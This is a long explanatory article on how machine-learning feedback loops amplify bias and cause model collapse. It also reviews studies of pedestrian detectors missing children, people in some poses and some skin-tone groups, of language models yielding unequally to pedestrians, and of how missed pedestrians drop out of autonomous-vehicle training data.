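In a hypothetical set of pictures of female healthcare workers, 67% are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will label every picture in an equally large new batch "nurse", raising the share of "nurse" labels in the combined set to 83%. A model that instead picked labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%.

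Always answering "nurse" is also the most accurate rule available. It is right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for random labels in the original proportions (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). But it distorts the data, because all its mistakes are false "nurse" labels.

In this extreme case, the loop makes the dataset more biased but not the classifier, which already answers "nurse" every time. A classifier's bias can grow if its answers follow the proportions in its training data but exaggerate them somewhat.

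### A limit on how far the bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto's procedure starts with a human-labelled dataset. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels another k. Developers add both batches to the existing data and train a new model from scratch on the combined dataset.

Suppose that people label a share p of the pictures "female", and that each new model exceeds the share in its training data by a fixed amount δ. Let x be the share in the training data after many rounds. The share stops changing when the new labels contain the same proportion as the old ones:

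(m + k)x = mp + k(x + δ)

This gives x = p + (k/m)δ. The model again exceeds its training data by δ, so its own share is

p + (k/m)δ + δ = p + [(m + k)/m]δ

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is also the worst case under more general conditions. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, then however many rounds follow, its bias differs from that of the human labels by at most

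[(m + k)/m] · δ

If people supply half of the new labels, the initial error can at most double. If they supply a fifth, it can grow fivefold, and if they supply none, the formula sets no limit. The growth may be slow, because the old human labels stay in the dataset. In the simplified version above, with people supplying a fifth of the new labels, the bias in the data is only a little over a third of the way to its final value when the dataset has grown tenfold.

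The theorem assumes that people keep taking the same kinds of pictures and labeling them the same way, and that m and k stay the same from round to round. It also requires δ to hold for every mixture of labels that the loop might produce, and not to increase as the dataset grows. Nobody can test every mixture, so Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model, and this estimate may be too low.

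The limit can also be too loose to be useful. If people label 70% of the pictures "female" and the first model labels 90% that way, δ is 20 percentage points. The formula then allows the share labeled "female" to reach 110% if half of the new labels come from people, and 170% if a fifth do. Both figures are above 100%, so the formula rules nothing out.

### What happened in the experiments

The 70% and 90% figures come from an experiment with imSitu, a collection of photographs for which a model has to name the activity and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities whose labels were already mostly female. They started with 50,000 examples and added 5,000 per round. After 16 rounds, the model's share of female labels had risen from 90% to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when they supplied half.

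The loop amplified the bias, but most of the distortion was already present in the first model, which was trained only on human labels. That model was 20 points too high, and the loop added another five to seven. Activities with a male majority became more male at the same time. A count of women across all the pictures could hide both changes because they would partly cancel out.

A second experiment used a version of CIFAR with five million artificially generated images. Half of the images showed dogs, and the experiment measured bias by the share that the model labelled "dog". Over 90 rounds, this share grew by 0.8 points when models supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Average accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed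 the increase in bias, which was small in this case.

Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference by how closely a model's outputs resemble random draws from its training data. Some neural networks produce outputs that resemble such draws even though they always pick the most likely label. A network that fits every training example exactly tends to give an ambiguous picture the label of the training examples most like it, and these examples have labels in roughly the original proportions.

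One experiment tested the idea by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, complete sentences. One version used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and the other used nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the likelier ones. The human text contained an average of 0.1 quotation marks per completion. With beam search, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds. This was more than the formula allowed, because beam search doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With nucleus sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

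The share of toxic completions fell instead, from 23% in the human text to 14.5% in the first model's output and 11.5% with beam search. A loop that moves a model further from human data can also produce a change that most people would welcome.

Training the beam-search model five times as long, so that it fitted its training text almost exactly, reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the share memorised from the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

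### Chains without any human labels

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied what happens when people supply no new labels. The first classifier learned from labels that stood in for human ones, and each later classifier learned from its predecessor's predictions. In two tests, the classifiers predicted whether a digit was at least 5, and the digit's colour stood for a social group. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10% to 15%. In the harder test, the gap between the groups' error rates widened by about 20 percentage points.

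If the researchers had tested the classifiers on labels from the previous generation, they would have found accuracy close to 100% and virtually equal error rates across groups. Each model copied its predecessor closely, but small differences add up. If every generation disagreed with the one before on 0.3% of cases and the disagreements never cancelled out, the last model would differ from the first on about 12%. To detect this drift, a developer needs a test set whose labels come from outside the chain of models, as Wyllie and colleagues had.

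They also ran chains in which each generation had a new classifier and a new image generator trained on pictures made by the previous generator. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the less common gender eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. The classifiers in that experiment were never much better than chance, so this disappearance is more informative than the fall in accuracy.

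Adding real data slowed the decline considerably when it made up half of each training set. Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing training examples so that every combination of group and label appeared equally often. This made the classifiers fairer in most of the tests, but not on FairFace, a collection of faces from seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few faces from some groups to balance the training set. They describe their set-up as a worst case because each model's synthetic training data comes only from the models immediately before it.

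### Bias growth and model collapse

The vanishing faces are an example of *model collapse*, in which models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Researchers define the term in different ways, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) sorts through the definitions.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2s, and reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Such losses are common in small samples, since at least one of the six numbers is missing from ten rolls 73% of the time. A generative model trained on a limited sample of another model's text or pictures can lose rare words, facts or faces in the same way.

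This kind of collapse differs from the growth of bias in the nurse example because it can happen even when the expected share of each label stays the same. Suppose a model picks labels at random in the same proportions as its training set, and each new set of 100 pictures replaces the old one. The expected share of nurses stays at 67% in every round, but the actual share varies randomly, and once it reaches 0% or 100% it can't change. In the long run, the set becomes all nurses two times out of three and all doctors one time out of three. A label that starts with a 1% share eventually disappears 99 times out of 100.

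A larger sample slows this drift because chance has less effect. It does not help with the classifier that always answers "nurse", which would distort a billion labels as much as a hundred. Random draws therefore remedy systematic bias but can still lead to collapse. In practice, a model may both favour common answers and lose rare ones by chance.

When new data is added to the old, each batch shifts the proportions less than the one before, as with the police department's urn, and the original human examples never disappear. Replacing the previous data each round removes this stabilizing effect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that collapse comes sooner when each round contains a larger share of generated data, and that performance on rare cases declines early. For a small minority group, the first signs of collapse may therefore look much like a growing bias.

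### Language models retrained on their own text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before a language model shows other signs of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model by current standards, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, so roughly half of each text was human-written. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

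After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's true profession and a similar one, for example nurse or physician. The table shows the typical gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, combined across the professions. For comparison, one model kept training on the original human biographies.

| Rounds after the first human training | Human text only | Continued biographies | Whole biographies |
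|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 points | 13.2 points | 13.2 points |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The gap widened with generated text and stayed about level with human text. Some of the changes fit familiar stereotypes. At the start, the model was nine points less likely to identify male nurses correctly than female nurses. After five rounds of continued biographies, the difference was 43 points.

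Proskurina and colleagues also tried restarting from the same original model in each round, so only the text carried over between rounds. With continued biographies, the gap jumped to 17.5 points in the first round and was 17.9 in the fifth, which is closer to persistence than to amplification. With whole biographies, it rose from 16.4 to 18.9. The results for single professions were erratic. In the restarted version with continued biographies, the gap for nurses swung between 8 and 49 points without a clear trend, so the rise to 43 deserves some caution.

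The paper describes growing bias as an early warning of collapse, partly because perplexity kept improving. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. With continued biographies, it fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But the researchers measured it on each round's training text, which became more predictable as the model wrote more of it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) likewise found that a fine-tuned language model was much more confident about text it had generated than about unseen text. A fall in perplexity measured this way is weak evidence that the model is improving.

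The comparison with human text provides better evidence. After four more rounds, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 34.6% with human text and to 33.8% with continued biographies. Most of the decline therefore probably came from training repeatedly on a small collection, whoever wrote it. The gender gap, however, widened only with generated text.

With whole biographies, the gap grew and then shrank to roughly its starting size. The model had hardly recovered, because by then its MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, and it was also worse at identifying professions. An auditor who looked only at the gap in round five would have missed the earlier increase and the damage to the model.

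### Adding human data and filtering out the rest

Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which enough human data prevented or reduced collapse. Human data is less effective against systematic bias. In the equation above, the training data settles at p + (k/m)δ, which is above the human share no matter how long people keep labeling. In the imSitu experiment, the model reached 95% female labels even though people supplied half of the new labels. More human labels lower this limit, but the bias disappears only if the model stops exaggerating its training data or its labels are kept out of the dataset.

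Filtering removes model-generated labels from the training data to limit how much the initial error can grow. Suppose people supply 1,000 labels per round and a model supplies 4,000, so that the initial error can grow fivefold. If a filter removes 90% of the model's labels, the multiplier falls from 5 to 1.4. But this calculation depends on knowing which labels are really human. If 500 of the 1,000 human labels came from people who accepted the model's suggestion without looking, there are really 500 human labels and 4,500 model labels, and the unfiltered multiplier is 10. People may also reject some suggestions and keep others, which Taori and Hashimoto's procedure does not include.

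Developers can try to recognise generated text from its style, or mark a model's output with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect later. Where they control the data, they can record which labels came from a model. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) analysed data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering in a mathematical model of language learning. They found theoretical support for these methods but also proved that the methods fail in some situations.

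Another kind of filter keeps only the pseudo-labels the model is confident about. This would work well for the pictures of healthcare workers, because a prediction of "nurse" with 67% probability would fall below any strict threshold. It works less well once training has made the model overconfident. Arazo and colleagues found that their network became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on, and a confidence filter lets such mistakes through.

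A filter that keeps only high-confidence labels can also remove correct labels unevenly. Suppose two groups each make up half of the unlabelled pictures, and the filter keeps 80% of the labels for group A but only 40% of those for group B. Group B then makes up a third of the new training data. The remaining labels may be more accurate, but the next model is trained on fewer examples of the people the current model has difficulty recognising.

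## Which pedestrians detectors miss more often

A self-driving car that uses cameras relies on a pedestrian detector, a program that searches each image for people and outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. It might give a box around a woman a score of 0.95 and a box around the child next to her a score of 0.40. The developer picks a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 would discard the child's box, but a threshold of 0.3 would keep it. Lower thresholds also keep more boxes around bollards and shadows, so the car may brake unnecessarily.

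Researchers test a detector against hand-drawn boxes around people. They usually count a person as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The miss rate is the share of people present whom the detector fails to find, measured in practice as the share of hand-drawn boxes without a match. Researchers usually test fairness by comparing miss rates between groups. They can't compare false alarms this way because an object mistaken for a person has no age or skin tone.

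The size of a gap depends on the threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, at four thresholds. The table compares people standing with their legs straight and together with people whose legs are bent or apart. Each group's miss rate is calculated from the paper's overall miss rates, its gaps and the share of people in each stance.

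| Threshold | Missed, legs together | Missed, legs bent or apart | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 26.3% | 14.2% | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 21.7% | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 60.9% | 45.2% | 15.7 | 1.3 |

As the threshold rises, the gap between the two miss rates more than triples in percentage points, but their ratio falls. The detector therefore becomes less fair by the first measure and more fair by the second.

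### Children

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison by age, gender and skin tone. It covers eight detectors, four general-purpose and four designed for pedestrians, tested on 8,311 street images. The images came from four test sets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, an American collection.

Two annotators independently labelled each person as male or female and as a child or an adult, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.93 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They produced 20,115 age labels, 591 of them for children, and 16,070 gender labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels already existed for BDD100K.

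| Comparison | Average miss rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.89% and 23.75% | 20.14 |
| Women and men | 21.52% and 20.32% | 1.19 |
| Light-skinned and dark-skinned people | 30.15% and 29.71% | 0.44 |

*Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, journal version) describes the proportion of undetected children as "20.14% higher" than that of adults, but this is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often, as did 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

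The gap in miss rates between adults and children is a poor guide, on its own, to which detector is safest for children. Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. CSP, which was designed to detect pedestrians, missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. CSP's gap is smaller both in percentage points and as a ratio, but it missed almost twice as many children.

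Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had earlier compared 33 mostly older methods. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, and the average miss rate across all 33 was 1.3 times as high for children. The paper puts the average difference at "0.04 percentage points", which evidently means four points. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only 7% of the 589 people pictured, or about 41, were children, so four points amounts to fewer than two children. The significance test compared methods that were all tested on the same children, so it cannot show whether they would do as badly on a different 41. Brandão also did all the labelling alone and used pictures that were not taken from cars. Li and colleagues' larger test has since confirmed the direction of the result.

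### After dark

In Li and colleagues' test, detectors missed 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night. For children, the miss rate rose from 41.3% to 63.2%, so the age gap widened from 22.5 to 25.5 points. But the published percentages imply that the night pictures contained only 71 labelled children, so chance alone could move their miss rate by about ten points either way. Detectors clearly miss more children at night than by day, but the wider age gap could be due to chance.

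The evidence on gender is stronger because it involves many more people. During the day, the detectors missed men and women about equally often. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

But about 4,000 people have an age label and no gender label, presumably because the annotators couldn't tell. If everyone with a gender label also has an age label, the detectors missed about 38% of those 4,000, compared with 21% of the people whose gender the annotators recorded. The gender comparison therefore leaves out many of the people whom detectors are most likely to miss. In the EuroCity night pictures, 39% of people with an age label had no gender label.

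Rain increased misses for children and adults by about the same amount, though the rainy pictures seem to include only 20 children. The gap between children and adults did not rise or fall steadily with contrast, and was largest at the middle of three contrast levels.

### The disputed skin-tone gap

The first preprint of Li and colleagues' study reported that detectors were 7.52% more accurate for light-skinned people. King's College London publicized the finding in August 2023 in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, and news outlets repeated it, including Government Technology in *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*. In the revised preprint, the gap is 0.44 percentage points, and detectors missed light-skinned people slightly more often. The abstract of *Bias behind the Wheel* doesn't mention a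 skin-tone gap.

It is unclear why the figure changed. The revised introduction still refers to "significant bias across different age and skin tone groups" just before it gives the new figure, which suggests that some of the text was not updated when the results changed. The choice of detectors affects the average, because the four general-purpose ones missed light-skinned people more often and three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often. But no detector in the revised results has a gap larger than 3.9 points, so no average of them could reach 7.52. Either the underlying counts or the way of measuring the gap must have changed. The revised figure is the one to cite. King's College London attributed the gap to training collections that contain too few dark-skinned people, but the revised results no longer show a clear gap.

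The study's counts of 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people match those in the BDD100K training images labelled for *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). Wilson and colleagues paid online workers to sort people into two halves of the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to predict how easily skin burns. In a trial with small images, even a single annotator gave the same person different labels on separate occasions. Wilson and colleagues therefore kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, and used a label only if two of three workers agreed. As a result, neither study provides much evidence about how skin tone relates to the detection of people far from the car.

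For their main test, Wilson and colleagues used 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people from a separate set of images, which they labelled themselves. They measured average precision, a score that rises as a detector finds more people and falls as it raises more false alarms. When a detector's box had to overlap the labelled box by the usual 50%, eight ready-made detectors averaged 92.0% for light-skinned people and 91.4% for dark-skinned people. When the required overlap was 75%, the scores were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. With a loose box, the car still detects the person but may place them slightly wrong.

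Even the larger gap is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. Some later accounts of the result are also inaccurate. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite it as showing lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, but at night the detector scored higher for dark-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them.

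Researchers also dispute what such labels measure. The labels record how someone's skin looks in one picture, under that day's light, not the person's race. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, object that the Fitzpatrick scale measures only how light or dark skin is, and they add a measure of hue. A detector could detect people in the lighter and darker halves of the scale equally well overall and still miss people with some skin colours more often within each half.

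### Pose, hidden legs and missing groups

Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoided subjective labels by calculating pose from the positions of 17 joints, which annotators had already marked. Their data covered 194,909 people in 31 European cities. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12. The gaps below are averages at a threshold of 0.25.

Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. This is a problem on any street with parked cars, which hide people's legs but not their heads. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind, and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera. Someone crossing in front of a car usually appears from the side. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together, who are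 often standing still, than for people with bent or separated legs.

Better detectors generally had smaller gaps. Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.6% of people overall and had the smallest gaps. Further training on pedestrian images reduced the effect of a hidden ankle on the small version of YOLOv12 from about 33 points to 21, but its overall miss rate at that threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

None of these studies gives a miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators cannot identify it consistently from a car's camera, although a wheelchair is easier to see than most disabilities. The pose results don't show whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often. Detectors evidently rely on the lower body, which looks different in a wheelchair, but they also detected people with bent knees better than people with straight ones.

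Comparisons between groups are also lacking for other sensors. Brandão notes that many self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and that biased training data could affect it too. A thermal camera detects heat, so it can show a person on an unlit street. However, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detectors that combined ordinary and thermal images performed poorly in new conditions because their training data were unbalanced.

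### Possible causes and what they imply

Children make up only 3% of the people with age labels in Li and colleagues' test sets and 7% of those in Brandão's French pictures, although 18% of France's population was under 15. Brandão suggests that many children are in school when photographers are out. If detectors miss children more often because the data has too few of them, developers should collect more pictures of children or give the existing ones more weight in training.

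Wilson and colleagues counted errors on dark-skinned people three times as heavily in training. The score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for dark-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for light-skinned people, so most of the gap remained. The pose data are further evidence that rare cases aren't always the hardest. Detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though people with straight arms were three times as common.

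Li and colleagues repeated their age comparison after randomly removing up to four-fifths of the adults from the test images, and found much the same gap. This doesn't rule out scarcity in the training data as a cause, because the removal left the training data unchanged and should hardly have affected the miss rate for adults.

Size probably matters more for children. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children and around undetected people both tended to be small. Suppose a detector needs a person to be 50 pixels tall, and a 1.7-metre adult reaches that height in the image at 60 metres. A 1.1-metre child reaches it at 39 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the difference in about a second and a half, so the driving system has that much less time to react to the child. Sharper cameras, detectors built for small objects, or lower speeds near schools would help more than adding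 pictures of children, which can't restore detail the camera never captured.

Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of scarcity in the training data by comparing children with adults who are equally tall in the image. Khoshkdahan and colleagues made a similar check for pose by repeating their analysis with only people who appeared larger in the image. The gaps between poses barely changed, so distance does not explain them.

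Occlusion can't explain much of the gap Li and colleagues found between children and adults, because they excluded people who were mostly hidden. It probably widens the gap on real streets, where a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide a whole child. Training can teach a detector to recognise a person from the head and shoulders, but if no part of the child is visible, the car needs another viewpoint or a lower speed.

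Poor light mainly raises the miss rate for all pedestrians, which is a reason to improve night sensors regardless of the effect on gaps between groups. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images or raising their contrast. Their comparison of day and night images doesn't show that this would work, because the streets, people and datasets also differed.

Labelling differences can also create an apparent gap. Wilson and colleagues used ready-made detectors trained on COCO, whose boxes generally leave out a person's umbrella or suitcase, while BDD100K's boxes often include them. When they trained one of the same networks on BDD100K instead, the skin-tone gap at 75% overlap fell from 9.5 to 6.3 points. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the datasets' different conventions for drawing boxes, which consistent labelling would fix. People whom annotators overlooked are a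 more serious problem, because the miss rate doesn't count them.

### Failing to see and failing to yield

A car can detect a pedestrian and still not stop. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Brandão attributes the crash to a low-confidence detection and cites a news report that the car detected the pedestrian but did not swerve. In such a case, whether the pedestrian counts as detected depends partly on the confidence threshold.

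Human drivers treat pedestrians differently even when they can see them. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes a University of Texas project that filmed two intersections in Austin for more than 1,000 hours and recorded over 3,000 interactions between drivers and pedestrians. Drivers were less likely to yield to people who appeared to be male, homeless, or Black or brown. The differences by skin tone and apparent homelessness remained after the researchers accounted for crossing against the signal or outside the crosswalk. Chandra Bhat, who led the project, warns that a car trained on such footage would reproduce the pattern. A better detector would not prevent this, because the bias would be in the examples of when to stop.

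Some developers now propose using general-purpose language models to make driving decisions. Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark, FairYield, to test how such models yield to pedestrians. They used Qwen-3-VL, a model that can interpret images, to describe photographs of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They checked the descriptions by hand, kept 3,157, and added details such as the pedestrian's gender, religion or disability. Because the text always mentions the pedestrian, a model's failure to stop can't be due to a failure to detect the person.

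Three of the four models stopped almost every time in most versions. The fourth, Qwen-3, typically stopped about 70% of the time. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, but for 61% of those described as female. All four stopped less often for people described as paralysed; Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time and Qwen-3 10%. Qwen-3 was also less likely to stop for people described as having ADHD, which a camera could not show, so some of these results reflect how the models respond to a word more than what is likely to happen at a crossing.

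A second test used photographs and models that can interpret them. It kept only the scenes where a model had classified the pedestrian as intending to cross and needing the car to stop. The model then answered separately whether the car should stop and what characteristics the person appeared to have. Across the four models, the typical share of "yes" answers on stopping ranged from 1% to 30%, which is far too low for safe driving regardless of bias. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as having fair skin and none it classified as having dark skin. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, stopping for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that differences between scenes may have affected the results. GPT-4o could not be audited this way because a rule meant to prevent discrimination stopped it from guessing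 people's characteristics.

The word "inherit" in the paper's title overstates the results, because drivers in Austin yielded less to men, while Qwen-3 yielded less to women. All the models except GPT-4o were small enough to run inside a car, but the study used static scenes, not vehicles. Removing personal details from a description might help, since the models tended to stop more often without them.

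### From a missed frame to a collision

Nearly all of this evidence comes from research detectors tested on single camera images. A moving car's camera captures the same person many times, usually at a larger size as the car gets closer. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector with Li and colleagues' average miss rates would miss a child in three successive frames 8.5% of the time and an adult 1.3% of the time. Both rates are much lower than for a single frame, but the child's is more than six times the adult's, compared with about twice in a single frame. Real errors are not independent, because a child in a dark coat against a dark hedge, for example, may be equally hard to detect in every frame, and then extra frames help much less. Tracking software, other sensors and the car's speed also affect whether a miss leads to a crash.

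Outsiders can't easily check how far these results apply to cars on the road. Government Technology quotes Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, as saying that manufacturers do not release details of their detection software. She was "quite sure" that they face the same biases because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the eight detectors in her study missed between 5% and 45% of adults, so a shared origin doesn't determine how well a finished product works.

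Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published crash rates that treat pedestrians as a single category. A combined rate can show whether the cars hit fewer people than human drivers do, but it can hide large differences between groups. If children accounted for 3% of pedestrian collisions and their risk doubled, the combined rate would rise by only 3%.

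## How missed pedestrians can enter the next training set

Most pedestrians are on the pavement, and a car whose detector misses one of them usually drives past without incident. The miss can still matter later, because developers use recordings from their cars to train the next detector.

Suppose a seven-year-old girl in a dark coat stands between two parked cars at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a partly automated car. The detector draws a box around her with a confidence score of 0.1, and the system discards it because the threshold is 0.3. She stays where she is, and the car passes her at 50 km/h. The recording may never leave the car. If it reaches the developer and someone labels her, it becomes a valuable training example because it shows the kind of person the detector misses. If nobody labels her, it can make the next detector worse.

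### Which recordings leave the car

A fleet records far more video than a developer can store, so the cars upload only selected clips. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, described its method in a December 2025 presentation. Each car runs small programs called triggers, which check the onboard model's output for events such as a jaywalking pedestrian or a large animal in the road. When a trigger fires, the car uploads the sensor data from before and after the event. The vast majority of driving sets off no trigger, so it stays out of the training data.

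Tesla also uses triggers, runs small neural networks that look for predefined scenarios, and constantly compares its model's predictions with what then happened, according to its head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. At Waymo, the cycle starts when a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025). *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) adds that riders and local communities report problems too.

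These triggers would probably all miss the girl. A trigger for children near parked cars can't fire, because the onboard model has not reported a child. A trigger for uncertain detections might catch a box that scored 0.28, but if it also caught every box at 0.1, it would upload many images of bollards and shadows. Comparing predictions with events doesn't help either, because the model predicted a clear road and the road stayed clear. A confident miss triggers no upload because it leaves no sign of an error in the data the triggers search.

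A missed pedestrian would be more likely to enter the next training set if she had stepped off the kerb and a human driver had braked. Rivian's triggers can flag cases where the driver's path differs from the one the model would have taken. A developer could also write a trigger for pedestrians who are first detected at close range, which would catch her if the detector first found her at 10 metres.

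If no trigger fires, a missed pedestrian is absent from the data, just as a refused loan applicant's repayment record is. These omissions alone can skew a dataset. Suppose 10% of the pedestrians on a street are children, and a trigger saves a picture of every pedestrian the onboard model detects. With the average miss rates that Li and colleagues measured, children would make up only 7.6% of the saved pedestrians.

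The clip may also reach the developer for another reason. Perhaps a cyclist runs a red light just as the car approaches the girl. That sets off a trigger for red-light runners, and the girl is in the background of the video.

### Labels from a larger model

Rivian says it labels the vast majority of its training data automatically, using large models that would be too slow to run in a car. Waymo also labels data automatically before it retrains its models.

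Such a model is larger than the detector in the car, and it can use later frames. About two seconds after the first frame, the car is 10 metres from the girl, and she appears four times as tall. If the labelling model finds her there, software can trace her back through the earlier frames and label her in those too. The training set then gains a correct label for a frame in which the car's detector missed her. But if the car turns off before it reaches her, or a parked van hides her until the car has passed, later frames won't help the model find her.

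A large model's labels can be a poor substitute for human ones. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) used OWLv2, a general-purpose model, to label street scenes from KITTI, a standard collection of German road images, and then trained small, fast detectors on those labels. The detectors' mean average precision (the average precision score described earlier, averaged over types of object) was 31% with the raw labels and 47% with a filter for bad ones. It rose to 58% when people supplied 10% of the labels, and to 78% when they supplied 25%. A car company's own labelling model, trained on road scenes and using several sensors, should do better than OWLv2.

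The filter in that study trains two detectors together, and each ignores the boxes that the other fits worst. This removes many false boxes, but it can't add a box for someone OWLv2 missed. It may also discard a correct box around a child who is hard to recognise, because the other detector is likely to fit that box badly too.

Developers also have to choose how confident the labelling model must be before they accept a label. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that a threshold suited to one dataset could hurt performance on another. When people had labelled a tenth of the images in BDD100K, the American dataset, a threshold of 0.9 filtered out so many boxes that performance fell by about three points. A strict threshold leaves more people unlabelled, even though the remaining boxes look clean.

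### What human reviewers find

A reviewer can check an existing box at a glance but has to search the whole image to find a missing one, as Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. If reviewers are only asked to accept or reject boxes, a company could have them check every automatic label and still leave the girl unlabeled.

Even people who label images from scratch overlook pedestrians. Penquitt and colleagues audited 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. They asked several annotators to mark every person without a box. At least 11 people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and at least 11 judged what that person was doing. In a spot check of 200 images, the audit seemed to have missed only about 0.5% of pedestrians.

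The audit found 206 missing or badly placed labels by its strictest count, which the paper reports as an error rate of "at least 18%". This count includes only clearly recognisable pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall and excludes regions that KITTI's makers deliberately did not fully label. The rate reaches 49% with looser criteria.

Only 97 of the 206 people had no box at all. The other 109 had a box that overlapped the correct one by less than half. This matters less for the loop, because training still treats them as people. About 10% of pedestrians therefore had no label. More than half of the 97 were between 25 and 40 pixels tall. The audit did not record ages, but a child is more likely than an adult at the same distance to fall into that range.

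Developers can save labour by running a detector over labelled images and having reviewers check only the places where it disagrees with the labels. Penquitt and colleagues tested this on a slightly larger set of 330 errors, which included the regions that KITTI left partly unlabelled. The detector Cascade R-CNN proposed boxes for 260 of them, and YOLOX for 186. Without a minimum height, the method missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors never proposed a box in the right place. The method finds many pedestrians whom annotators forgot to label, but it is weakest for those whom detectors tend to miss.

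A thorough audit is also slow. Checking each box took about two minutes of annotators' time, on top of the time needed to draw it. The quickest check, in which annotators judged only whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors.

### Why an unlabelled person counts as background

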